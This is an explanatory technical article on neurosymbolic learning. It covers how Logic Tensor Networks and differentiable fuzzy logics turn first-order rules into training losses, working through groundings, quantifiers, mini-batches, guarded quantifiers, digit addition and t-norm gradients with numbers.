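# Training neural networks against logical knowledge bases

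## What it means to train a network on rules

Training a neural network against a logical knowledge base means using written rules alongside examples. Someone who knows a domain writes facts and general rules about it as logical formulas. Software turns the formulas into a function that measures how far the network's outputs violate them, and training reduces that measure together with the error on the examples. The technique belongs to neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with reasoning over explicit symbols. Its best-known form is Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016.

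### Networks, losses and labels

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written θ. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a number between 0 and 1 for "this is a chair". A large network has billions of parameters. They start out more or less random, so the first outputs are useless.

Training needs a loss, which is a function that returns one number, large when the outputs are bad and small when they are good. For a photograph that a person has labelled "chair", a common loss is −log p, where p is the network's output for "chair". If p is 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and if p is 0.1 it is about 2.3. Gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step. It computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter (how much the loss would change if that parameter alone rose a little) and moves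 all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L, the gradient, is the list of those derivatives, and η is the step size. Training repeats this update many thousands of times. Where the loss is flat, the derivatives are zero and the parameters do not change.

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. Labelling takes a lot of work because somebody has to look at each photograph, while unlabelled photographs are easy to collect. Semi-supervised learning uses a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. The loss −log p can't be computed for an unlabelled photograph, because without a label we don't know which output should be high, but a rule can provide feedback instead. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that a loss term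 built from rules suits semi-supervised learning because it doesn't depend on labels.

### Facts and rules in first-order logic

Most of the work on Logic Tensor Networks writes its rules in first-order logic, which has a small vocabulary.

| Kind of symbol | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Alice, Rome | a particular thing |
| Variable | x, y | any thing of some kind |
| Predicate | smokes(x), livesIn(Alice, Rome) | a property or a relation, true or false of its arguments |
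| Function | fatherOf(x), age(x) | another thing or a quantity, given its argument |
| Connective | ¬, ∧, ∨, → | "not", "and", "or", "if … then" |
| Quantifier | ∀x, ∃y | "for all x", "there exists a y" |

A knowledge base is a set of formulas in this language. Some are facts about particular things and others are general rules. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, used a standard toy case with fourteen people, named a to n. The facts record who smokes, who is friends with whom and, for eight of the fourteen, who has cancer. Among the rules are that friendship is mutual, that everyone has a friend, that smoking causes cancer, and that friends of smokers smoke:

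∀x ∀y (smokes(x) ∧ friend(x, y) → smokes(y))

This knowledge base contradicts itself. Person a smokes and is a friend of b, so the rule implies that b smokes, but one of the facts says that b does not. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, which would make the knowledge base useless. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez instead treat the problem as approximation and search for the assignment of truth values that satisfies as much of the knowledge base as possible.

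Ordinary labels can also be written as logical facts. In *Logic Tensor Networks*, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) label a picture of a handwritten nine by adding the fact nine(img₁) and perhaps ¬eight(img₁). A vaguer annotation, "an eight or a nine", becomes eight(img₁) ∨ nine(img₁), which a conventional label cannot express.

### How a rule corrects a prediction

Suppose a network receives a photograph in which two objects are marked, and nobody has labelled either. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, use such a case with one everyday rule, that the parts of a chair are cushions or armrests:

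∀x ∀y (chair(x) ∧ partOf(y, x) → cushion(y) ∨ armRest(y))

The network's outputs are high for "the first object is a chair" and "the second object is part of the first". Its outputs for what the second object is are inconclusive, though clearly higher for "cushion" than for "armrest". A human supervisor who had only the rule could still improve on this. The "if" half of the rule very probably holds, so the second object should be a cushion or an armrest, and "cushion" is already the more likely of the two. The supervisor would therefore ask for a higher output for "cushion". Training on rules automates this correction for every unlabelled photograph in the collection.

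The correction is a guess, though, because the formula is also true if the first object is not a chair or the second is not part of it. Lowering the number for either claim would also remove the violation. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) gives a simpler example, in which a network's outputs make a traffic light both red and green, and a rule forbids that. Red alone, green alone and neither would all satisfy the rule, but only one of them matches the actual light. Which one training moves towards depends on the derivatives, which depend on the arithmetic used for "and", "or" and "if".

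The chair rule is also false for most chairs, which have legs and a back. A network trained to follow it closely would learn to classify chair legs as cushions. The method can help a model only if someone has written rules that are at least mostly right.

### Why truth has to become continuous

Gradient descent cannot use the two truth values of classical logic. With a threshold of one half, an output of 0.72 for "chair" makes the statement true. A small change in a parameter may move the output to 0.73, but the statement stays true, and the truth value of every rule that contains it stays the same. The derivative is therefore zero, and gradient descent cannot tell which way to change the parameter, however badly the network breaks the rule. At the threshold, the truth value jumps from 0 to 1 and has no derivative.

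Ordinary classification has the same difficulty because its final answers are also discrete. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, note that no differentiable loss exists directly on such answers, which is why the usual losses use the network's raw scores before rounding. Rules need similar treatment, and van Krieken describes two ways to do this.

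One is to relax the logic itself. Fuzzy logic allows any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and replaces each connective and quantifier with a function on those values. The truth value of a whole rule then rises and falls smoothly with the network's outputs, and its shortfall from 1 can go into the loss. In the simplest arrangement

L = L_data + λ · (1 − truth value of the rules)

where λ sets how much the rules count against the data. Van Krieken and colleagues call a logic that comes with a translation of this kind, from formulas to differentiable losses, a differentiable logic. The other way keeps truth at 0 or 1 and treats the network's outputs as probabilities. The probability that a rule holds is again a smooth function of the parameters, and the "semantic loss" is built on it.

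Badreddine and colleagues also use degrees of truth because real rules have exceptions and real categories have blurred edges. This is a claim about the world, whereas the need for a gradient comes from the training algorithm. The two reasons are a little awkward to combine, because a value of 0.7 in Logic Tensor Networks may mean that an object is a borderline chair or that the network is not fully trained, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the value alone.

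### Where rules can enter a system

Ledaguenel and colleagues divide a classifier into a model that produces scores, a loss that evaluates the scores during training, and an inference step that converts the scores into a final answer. Logical rules can be added to any of these three parts.

- Rules in the loss act on the parameters during training. Afterwards, as Daniele, van Krieken and colleagues (2022), in *Refining neural network predictions using background knowledge*, observe, developers often discard the logic even where it would still be useful. Such rules are soft constraints: training penalises a violation, but the finished network can still commit one.
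- Rules in the architecture shape the network itself. The survey by Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, traces this back to KBANN, a system of 1989 that made input neurons out of the supporting facts, hidden neurons out of the intermediate conclusions and output neurons out of the final ones. KBANN went on to adjust the resulting weights by training, which could corrupt the rules it had started from. Some newer systems add a last layer that forces every output to comply, which makes the rules hard constraints.
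- Rules at inference leave training alone. The network learns from data, and a final step picks the most probable answer among those the rules permit. Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that, as long as the true labels obey the rules, this step never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The rules can also change after training.

Many systems combine these approaches, for instance by pairing a constraint layer with a matching loss. Training against a knowledge base means putting the rules in the loss, and the other two approaches are alternatives to it.

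A penalty in the training loss cannot guarantee that the final answers obey the rules, whereas a constraint layer or an inference step can. Ledaguenel and colleagues also report that their inference-only method gives more accurate systems with fewer resources, but their setting is limited to a fixed list of yes-or-no labels and rules without variables or quantifiers. The argument for the loss is that it allows more expressive rules. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) argue that current networks can represent simple logics and fragments of first-order logic, but not all of it. Logic Tensor Networks avoid this limit by keeping the logic outside the network, where the full language remains available. The network can then have almost any design, and the rules add no computation after training.

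### Where the method came from

Penalties built from first-order rules are older than Logic Tensor Networks. A group at the University of Siena developed them under the name semantic-based regularisation, at first for kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with stored examples. *Multitask Kernel-based Learning with First-Order Logic Constraints* (Diligenti, Gori and colleagues, 2023) is an early account that went online long after the work was done. The same four researchers published the approach in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2012.

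Diligenti, Gori and colleagues use a loss with three parts: the error on labelled examples, a term that keeps the model simple, and a penalty for broken rules, averaged over labelled and unlabelled examples. The penalty gives the loss many local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. They thought direct optimisation "likely to be hopeless", so they first trained on the labelled examples until the model converged, then added the rule penalty.

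One of their tests shows why people hoped rules would reduce the amount of data needed. The task was to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and the rule was that points close together belong to the same class. With four labelled points, accuracy was 59.6% with the rule and 40.4% without it. With twelve, the advantage had almost gone, at 72.3% against 71.2%. The comparison somewhat overstates the rule's benefit, because the model with the rule also had 100 unlabelled points, and 40.4% is worse than random guessing if the two classes are equally common.

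For years, semantic-based regularisation applied its rules only during training. Sacca’, Diligenti and Gori (2013) described this as "hoping" that learning would store the knowledge in the parameters, and extended the method to apply the rules at test time too. *Learning efficiently in semantic based regularization* (Diligenti, Gori and Scoca, 2016) replaced the method's kernel machines with neural networks.

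Serafini and d'Avila Garcez published Logic Tensor Networks in the same year. They defined a language, Real Logic, that maps every symbol to a numerical counterpart. An object becomes a list of numbers, and a predicate becomes a network that returns a truth value. They called this mapping grounding. A year later, Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2017), in *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation*, applied the framework to photographs to classify objects and detect which were parts of which. The chair rule belongs to this kind of task. Badreddine and colleagues then rewrote the whole formalism, with typed objects, more flexible quantifiers and fixes for operators whose gradients vanish or explode. Their paper, published in a journal in 2022, is now the standard description.

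Semantic-based regularisation and Logic Tensor Networks are very similar approaches. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) classifies systems of this kind along seven dimensions and gives the two the same entry on all seven.

### Three promises

Advocates have made three promises for combining networks with logic, each a reply to a standing complaint about deep learning.

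The first is data efficiency. Van Krieken and colleagues argue that networks need many examples to learn even a simple concept, whereas a single logical statement can express a piece of domain knowledge. Giunchiglia and colleagues list learning from less data as one of the main aims of the literature.

Explainability is the second reason to train a network on rules. Badreddine and colleagues write that purely neural models "lack comprehensibility" and contrast them with symbols that people can read. If parts of a model correspond to names such as "chair" and "cushion", a person should be able to query the model using those names.

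The third promised benefit is control, meaning that a developer should be able to state in advance how a model must behave and get a model that behaves that way. Giunchiglia and colleagues expect that writing a requirements specification will become as routine for machine-learning models as it is for other software.

Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, make all three promises: users can interpret a system and intervene in it, the system can offer guarantees of correctness or fairness, and the model is more compact and data-efficient. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* still made these promises in November 2026, recommending the approach because it is interpretable, makes up for poor data, and uses rules as safety guardrails.

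D'Avila Garcez, a co-inventor of Logic Tensor Networks, is an author of several of these statements. Most of them are about neurosymbolic AI in general, and some apply less well than others to rules in a loss. The promise of control applies least well, because the guarantees that Giunchiglia and colleagues describe come from systems with the rules built into the network. A penalty during training does not guarantee that the network will follow the rules.

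## How formulas are connected to data

The chair rule uses the symbols chair, partOf, cushion and armRest. A computer can calculate how badly a photograph violates the rule only after someone has decided which numbers represent the objects and which functions represent the predicates. In Real Logic, the language of Logic Tensor Networks, this assignment is called the grounding and written 𝒢. Badreddine and colleagues treat the grounding as part of the knowledge base, so changing it produces a different theory even if the formulas stay the same.

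### From symbols to tensors

Real Logic represents every object as a tensor, an array of numbers with any number of axes. A single number has no axes, a vector has one and a matrix has two. A colour picture has three: height, width and colour channel (red, green or blue). The grounding handles each kind of symbol separately.

- A domain is a type of thing, such as people or towns, and its grounding is a set of tensors. For small greyscale pictures this could be all 28 × 28 × 1 arrays with values from 0 to 1. Domains also exclude nonsense: if livesIn takes a person and a town, then livesIn(Alice, Rome) is a formula and livesIn(Bob, Charlie) is not.
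- A constant gets one tensor from the right domain. For img₁ this is the pixel values of the first picture.
- A variable gets a finite sequence of tensors, 𝒢(x) = ⟨d₁, …, d_k⟩.
- A function gets a computation that turns tensors into other tensors. It may be fixed, like the distance between two points, or it may be a network with parameters to learn. One of Badreddine and colleagues' examples is a network that takes six numbers about a house, such as its age and its distance from the nearest station, and returns a price.
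- A predicate gets a computation that returns a number from 0 to 1. This is usually a network whose last step is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into that range.

Real Logic departs most from textbook logic in its treatment of variables. In textbook logic, x stands for any member of the domain, including members that nobody has recorded. In Real Logic, x is a list of k particular individuals, which can include repeats, as data sets often do, and "for all x" covers only the individuals on that list.

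Carraro, Serafini and Aiolli (2024), in *LTNtorch*, which describes a software library for Logic Tensor Networks, give a small complete example. The task is to tell dogs from cats. The variable dog gets a list of dog pictures, the variable cat gets a list of cat pictures, and the predicate Dog gets an image-recognition network. The knowledge base has two formulas:

∀dog Dog(dog)

∀cat ¬Dog(cat)

The labels are now part of the grounding, because a picture counts as a dog by being on the list for the variable dog.

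Constants can also be learned. The toy example about smoking includes facts about its fourteen people but no measurements of them. Badreddine and colleagues gave each person a vector of five random numbers, called an embedding, and trained these vectors together with small networks for smokes, friend and cancer. They kept the networks simple so that most of the learning would happen in the embeddings. In a two-dimensional plot of the trained embeddings, a straight line seemed enough to separate smokers from non-smokers. The drawback is that a fifteenth person would need a new embedding and more training, whereas a network that takes pixels as input can classify a new picture immediately.

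### Grounding is not instantiation

Logicians already used the word "grounding" for replacing the variables in a formula with constants, which turns the rule smokes(x) → cancer(x) into smokes(a) → cancer(a), smokes(b) → cancer(b), and so on. Badreddine and colleagues call this "instantiation" to distinguish it from the new use of "grounding". Van Krieken and colleagues found the new use "potentially confusing" and wrote "embedded interpretation" instead. The older sense is still common. For example, *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) is entirely about instantiation.

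Instantiation turns a formula into more formulas, while grounding turns a symbol into numbers or a function. In Real Logic, the software never writes out the instantiated formulas, because each variable already represents its whole list of individuals. It evaluates these individuals together as one array, which covers the same number of cases as writing the formulas out would.

### One axis for every variable

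Take the formula "everyone has a friend who smokes":

∀x ∃y (friend(x, y) ∧ smokes(y))

Suppose that x has three individuals and y has two. Carraro and colleagues work through a formula of this shape as follows.

1. The atom friend(x, y) contains two variables, so the software runs the network on all six pairs. The result is a 3 × 2 tensor with one axis for x and one for y.
2. The atom smokes(y) contains one variable and gives two numbers.
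3. The "and" needs two tensors of the same shape. The software copies the two smokes values along the x axis, which programmers call broadcasting, and combines the tensors entry by entry.
4. "There exists a y" collapses the y axis and leaves one number for each x.
5. "For all x" collapses the x axis and leaves a single truth value for the formula.

The table uses invented numbers, with smokes(y₁) = 0.8 and smokes(y₂) = 0.5. It uses multiplication for "and" and the largest value in each row for "there exists".

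| | friend(x, y₁) | friend(x, y₂) | with smokes, y₁ | with smokes, y₂ | ∃y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If "for all" takes the smallest value in the last column, the formula has truth value 0.15, because x₃ probably has no friend who smokes. Logic Tensor Networks use smoother functions instead of the maximum and minimum, but the axes work the same way.

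In general, a formula with n free variables has a tensor with n axes, and the length of each axis is the number of individuals in that variable. The entry at position (i₁, …, iₙ) uses the i₁-th individual of the first variable, the i₂-th individual of the second, and so on. If every variable has k individuals, the tensor has

k × k × … × k = kⁿ

entries. With fourteen people, a rule about pairs has 196 cases and a rule about triples, such as "friends of friends are friends", has 2,744. With 10,000 photographs the numbers are 100 million and a trillion.

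Instantiation has the same problem. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) gives the same formula for the number of instantiated rules, and its system avoids most of the computation by generating only the rules that could influence the result. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* describes this as a trade-off between writing out every case, which keeps all the information in the rules but scales badly, and selecting cases by rules of thumb, which takes less computation but guarantees nothing. In its experiments, how the cases were chosen often mattered as much as the choice of neurosymbolic method.

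The figure kⁿ counts truth values, and the number of network evaluations can be much lower. LTNtorch's *LTN broadcasting* uses the example P(x, y) ∧ Q(z, u), where the four variables have 2, 4, 3 and 6 individuals. P needs 8 evaluations and Q needs 18, but their conjunction has 2 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 144 entries. Multiplying two numbers takes much less compute than running a network. A formula with many variables can therefore be practical to evaluate if each predicate takes only one or two of them, though the formula's tensor still has to fit in memory.

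### What a mini-batch does to "for all"

Networks usually learn from mini-batches, small samples of the data that change at every training step. In Carraro and colleagues' code, the variables get a new grounding at each step. The variable dog stands for the dog pictures in the current batch, so "for all dogs" means all the dogs in that batch.

Van Krieken points out that this makes the computation unsound, because the same formula has different truth values on different batches. If one photograph in a thousand breaks a rule, about 97% of batches of 32 will contain no exceptions, and the rule will be perfectly satisfied on those batches. This is tolerable for a rule with one variable, since ordinary training also relies on noisy samples and the exceptions eventually turn up.

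If both variables in a rule about pairs, x and y, range over the current batch, training covers only pairs that land in the same batch. One pass through 10,000 photographs in batches of 32 covers about 320,000 of the 100 million pairs, or 0.3%.

Evaluating "there exists" over a batch can make a true rule look false. If the rule is "everyone has a friend" and each batch holds 32 of 10,000 people, most people's friends will be missing from the batch, and training will push the network to predict friendships between strangers. To avoid this, the variable under "there exists" should range over all the candidates, which is easy with fourteen people or ten digits.

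Batch size can also change how much a rule influences the network. *logLTN* (2023) shows that if a system sums the logarithms of the truth values, a "for all" rule gains influence as the batch grows and can outweigh a "there exists" rule. Averaging the logarithms removes this effect.

*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) raises the more basic objection that even the full data set is the wrong thing to quantify over. A data set is a finite sample from an unknown distribution, and the trained network is supposed to work on the whole distribution. The paper therefore interprets quantifiers as expectations, or averages over the distribution, which a batch can only estimate.

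This matters most for rules about inputs that no data set contains, such as the rule that no small change to a picture may change its classification. A Real Logic variable can list only some of the infinitely many small changes. DL2, another differentiable logic, searches around each picture for the change that most violates the rule, and trains the network on the changed picture.

### Matching samples with their labels

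Evaluating every combination is the wrong approach for labelled data. If x lists 64 pictures and y lists their 64 labels, the formula ∀x ∀y p(x, y) requires every picture to have every label. Real Logic has a second form of quantification for this case:

∀Diag(x, y) p(x, y)

This pairs the first picture with the first label, the second with the second, and so on. The name comes from the 64 × 64 grid of all combinations, where the matching pairs lie on the diagonal. The software builds only the diagonal, so it needs 64 evaluations instead of 4,096.

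Badreddine and colleagues use diagonal quantification in the house-price example, where x lists the houses, y lists their actual prices and f is the network:

∀Diag(x, y) eq(f(x), y)

The predicate eq is a soft version of equality. Its value is e^(−0.05·d), where d is the gap between the predicted and actual price, so a perfect prediction gives 1 and a gap of 10 gives about 0.61. An ordinary task of predicting a number can be written this way as a knowledge base with one formula.

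### Guarded quantifiers

Often a rule should apply only to some individuals. A guarded quantifier has a condition attached, and the aggregation skips every case that fails it. For example, "everyone has a parent who is older than they are" becomes

∀y (∃x : age(x) > age(y) (parent(x, y)))

In classical logic, "for all x with m, φ" and "for all x, m implies φ" are equivalent. In Real Logic, their truth values can differ. Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three individuals, where m is false for the first and true for the other two, and φ has the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. They compute "m implies φ" as 1 − m + m·φ and "for all" as the plain average. The first formula averages φ over only the two individuals that satisfy m, which gives (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75. The second averages the implication over all three, which gives (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.83.

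| | m | φ | m implies φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The guarded formula averages 0.7 and 0.8, which gives 0.75. The implication averages 1, 0.7 and 0.8, which gives 0.833. The difference comes from x₁, which satisfies the implication only because the rule doesn't apply to it.

The gap grows when the condition is rare. If x had a thousand individuals and only x₂ and x₃ met the condition, the guarded formula would still give 0.75, but the implication would give 0.9995, making the rule look almost perfectly satisfied. Raising φ for x₂ by a small amount would raise the guarded value by half that amount and the implication's value by a thousandth of it, so training on the implication would barely correct x₂ and x₃.

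A guard also stops training from removing a violation of the chair rule by lowering the output for "chair", because a guard is a yes-or-no test with no derivative. If the guard is "chair(x) ∧ partOf(y, x) is above 0.5", training can only correct the violation by raising the outputs for "cushion" and "armrest". This helps if the network is right that x is a chair, but if x is actually a table, training will teach the network to label the table's legs as cushions or armrests.

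According to LTNtorch's *Quantification in Logic Tensor Networks*, the library computes the whole tensor before masking the entries that fail the guard's condition. Guards therefore save less computation than they would if the library filtered first. If no entry passes, Badreddine and colleagues set "for all" to 1 and "there exists" to 0.

*NeSySpec* (2026), a system that audits engineering specifications for aircraft, uses a guard to exclude every constraint whose evidence is unavailable and bases its verdict on the rest. An auditor who uses guards this way should also report how many constraints remained, because a high score might be based on very few of them.

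Conditions can also refer to order. In the original framework a variable is a flat list, with no built-in record of which video frame follows which. Rinaldi and Serafini (2026), in *sLTN*, add named axes for time, position or the nodes of a graph. In their example, 32 videos of eight frames form a 32 × 8 × 1 × 28 × 28 tensor, and each video shows someone gradually drawing a digit. One rule is that a digit, once complete, stays complete:

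∀t, t′ | next(t, t′) : (complete(x_t) → complete(x_t′))

Here next is an 8 × 8 grid of zeros and ones that picks out the seven pairs of consecutive frames.

### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard test problem for these methods combines both kinds of quantifier. Each example consists of two pictures of handwritten digits and the sum of the digits. Nobody tells the network which digit either picture shows. It has to learn to recognise digits from the sums alone, with the help of a rule about addition. Badreddine and colleagues took the task from DeepProbLog, a system that combines networks with probabilistic logic programs, and wrote the rule as

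∀Diag(x, y, n) (∃d₁, d₂ : d₁ + d₂ = n (digit(x, d₁) ∧ digit(y, d₂)))

The variables x and y list the pictures and n lists the sums, and Diag keeps each pair of pictures with its own sum. The variables d₁ and d₂ both have the grounding ⟨0, 1, …, 9⟩. The predicate digit(x, d) is the network's output for "picture x shows the digit d". The formula means that for every example, the first picture shows one digit and the second shows another, possibly equal, digit, and the two add up to the given sum.

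If the sum is 3, the guard keeps four of the hundred pairs of digits: (0, 3), (3, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). Only these pairs receive gradient, so training raises the network's outputs for some of the digits 0 to 3, but the sum doesn't determine which of the four pairs is correct. A sum of 0 or 18 leaves one pair, which gives as much information as two ordinary labels, while a sum of 9 leaves ten. For two-digit numbers, a sum of 130 leaves 69 of the 10,000 combinations of four digits.

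The two devices also keep the problem small. A batch of 32 examples gives 32 × 10 × 10 = 3,200 combinations before the guard is applied. Without Diag, x, y and n would each have a separate axis, giving over three million combinations, nearly all with the wrong sum for the pictures. Other systems reduce the number in other ways. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) counts 1,900 instantiations of a similar rule for a single pair of pictures, from ten digits, ten digits and nineteen possible sums. A theorem prover that starts from the given sum produces only the relevant instantiations, for example five when the sum is 4.

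### Knowledge inside the grounding

The addition rule doesn't include the fact that a picture shows only one digit. Badreddine and colleagues put that fact into the network. Its last layer is a softmax, which turns ten raw scores z₀, …, z₉ into

digit(x, i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₀) + … + e^(z₉))

The ten outputs always add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. When the digits sum to 3 and training raises the outputs for 0 to 3, the outputs for 4 to 9 fall, even though the formula gives them no gradient of their own.

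The same knowledge can go into a formula or into the grounding, and Badreddine and colleagues do both. For irises, which belong to one of three species, they use a softmax and write no rule about exclusivity. For crabs, which are blue or orange and also male or female, a single softmax over the four labels would be wrong, because every crab has two of them. They gave each label its own sigmoid output and wrote the exclusions as rules:

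∀x ¬(P(x, blue) ∧ P(x, orange))

∀x ¬(P(x, male) ∧ P(x, female))

The crab rules are soft constraints, but the softmax is a hard one because no parameter setting can make the values for two iris species both exceed one half.

Besides making the classes mutually exclusive, a softmax assumes that one of them applies. Its outputs add up to 1, so a digit network will spread them over the ten digits even when the picture shows a letter. To handle frames in which the digit was still incomplete, Rinaldi and Serafini added an eleventh class, "unknown".

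Developers can also encode knowledge in fixed functions and ranges, such as by defining similarity as the cosine of the angle between two vectors or restricting an age to values between 0 and 100. None of this knowledge appears in the formulas. For example, the iris formulas are three statements about labelled flowers, and nothing in them indicates that a flower can't belong to two species.

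## Truth values for "and", "or", "not" and "if-then"

The grounding produces a number for chair(x) and another for partOf(y, x), and the connectives combine these numbers into a truth value for the whole rule. Fuzzy logic has many versions of each connective. They all match classical logic when the inputs are 0 or 1, but they give different values for inputs in between, where a network's outputs lie during training. Their derivatives also differ, which affects which outputs training changes and by how much.

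### Three versions of "and" and "or"

A t-norm T(a, b) computes the truth value of "A and B" from the truth values a and b. It must meet four conditions. The order and grouping of the inputs don't affect the result, and raising an input never lowers the result. The fourth condition is T(1, a) = a, which means that combining a statement with one that is certainly true leaves its truth value unchanged.

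The usual truth value for "not A" is 1 − a. "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)", so every t-norm has a matching disjunction:

S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b)

Three t-norms are standard.

| | A and B | A or B | Derivative of "and" with respect to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 if a is the smaller input, otherwise 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 if a + b > 1, otherwise 0 |
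| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | b |

The Gödel operators send gradient to only one input. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the same is true of any formula built from such operators, so each training step corrects at most one output per formula. Training can also get stuck. For example, if "(A or B) and (not A or C)" starts with a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the first half has truth value 0.4 and the second 0.6, so training raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second half has the lower value, and training lowers a again. The formula would be fully true with a and c at 1, but c never receives any gradient. From random starting values, training found a full solution 88.8% of the time.

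With the Łukasiewicz "and", either both inputs get a gradient of 1 or both get 0. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, the conjunction is completely false and its gradient is zero, so training can't raise its truth value. The gradient is zero for half of all possible pairs. The Łukasiewicz "or" also has zero gradient for half of them, but this matters less because the disjunction is already fully true in those cases.

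The product operators have a gradient almost everywhere, but for "and" it is weakest when the inputs are furthest from true. The derivative with respect to a is b, so two inputs of 0.9 each get a derivative of 0.9, while two inputs of 0.1 get only 0.1. Long conjunctions make this worse. With ten inputs of 0.5, each derivative is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. The product "or" is more sensible, because its derivative with respect to a is 1 − b, so training raises a more strongly when b is low.

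There are still a few points where the product gradients vanish completely, such as a = b = 0 for "and" and a = b = 1 for "or". A sigmoid never reaches these values in theory, but rounding on a computer can produce them, and so can a fixed predicate. Badreddine and colleagues therefore move the inputs slightly before applying the operators:

π₀(a) = (1 − ε)a + ε

π₁(a) = (1 − ε)a

Here ε is a very small positive number. The stable "and" uses π₀ on both inputs, which keeps them above 0, and the stable "or" uses π₁ on both, which keeps them below 1. The stable "if-then" uses π₀ on the "if" half and π₁ on the "then" half. With ε = 0.0001, the gradient of "and" at a = b = 0 is about 0.0001, which is too small to change the network much. The shift is more useful for later steps such as logarithms, which have an infinite derivative at 0.

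None of the three systems keeps every law of classical logic. The table shows what happens when A has truth value 0.5.

| Formula | Classical law | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | same as A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A or not A | always 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A and not A | always 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Two formulas that are equivalent in classical logic can therefore give different losses. Repeating a condition makes no difference under the Gödel operators, but it lowers the truth value under the other two. Even a tautology can affect training. The product value of "A or not A" is 1 − a(1 − a), which rises as a moves towards 0 or 1, so training on it would make the network's predictions more confident without any evidence.

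Negation also involves a compromise. The textbook versions of Gödel and product logic define "not A" as 1 if A's truth value a is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*). This function is flat almost everywhere, so it is useless for gradient descent. Van Krieken and colleagues instead use 1 − a with every t-norm.

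### Two versions of "if-then"

In the rule "if A then C", A is the antecedent and C is the consequent, with truth values a and c. There are two common ways to get an implication from a t-norm T. An S-implication treats the rule as "not A, or C". An R-implication gives the rule the largest truth value b for which T(a, b) ≤ c, which is 1 whenever the consequent is at least as true as the antecedent.

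| | S-implication | R-implication |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | max(1 − a, c) | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | the same |
| Product | 1 − a + a · c | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c / a |

The product S-implication is called the Reichenbach implication, and the product R-implication is called the Goguen implication. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares the laws that these functions obey. The Gödel and product S-implications obey contraposition (that "if A then C" equals "if not C then not A") but not the law that "if A then A" is always true. The Gödel and product R-implications obey the second law but not contraposition. Only the Łukasiewicz implication obeys both.

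R-implications are poor choices for training. They have no gradient when the antecedent's truth value a is at most the consequent's truth value c, which covers half of all pairs. If the rule is "ravens are black" and the network returns 0.499 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black", both values are uncertain, but the rule gives no gradient to change either. The Gödel R-implication never gives a gradient for the antecedent. The Goguen implication can give a very large gradient for the consequent when the antecedent is probably false. With 0.1 for "raven" and 0 for "black", its derivative with respect to "black" is 10.

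### The chair rule in numbers

The rule that parts of a chair are cushions or armrests shows how much the choice matters. Van Krieken and colleagues give the network these outputs: 0.9 for "the first object is a chair", 0.95 for "the second is part of the first", 0.5 for "the second is a cushion" and 0.1 for "the second is an armrest". With the product operators and the Reichenbach implication, the calculation is

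antecedent = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

consequent = 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

rule = 1 − 0.855 + 0.855 × 0.55 ≈ 0.615

The chain rule then gives a derivative of 0.855 × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.77 for the "cushion" output and −(1 − 0.55) × 0.95 ≈ −0.43 for the "chair" output. The table also shows the results for the other two systems, using their S-implications.

| Output | Value | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
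|---|---|---|---|---|
| cushion | 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +0.77 |
| armRest | 0.1 | 0 | +1 | +0.43 |
| chair | 0.9 | 0 | −1 | −0.43 |
| partOf | 0.95 | 0 | −1 | −0.41 |
| Truth value of the rule | | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.615 |

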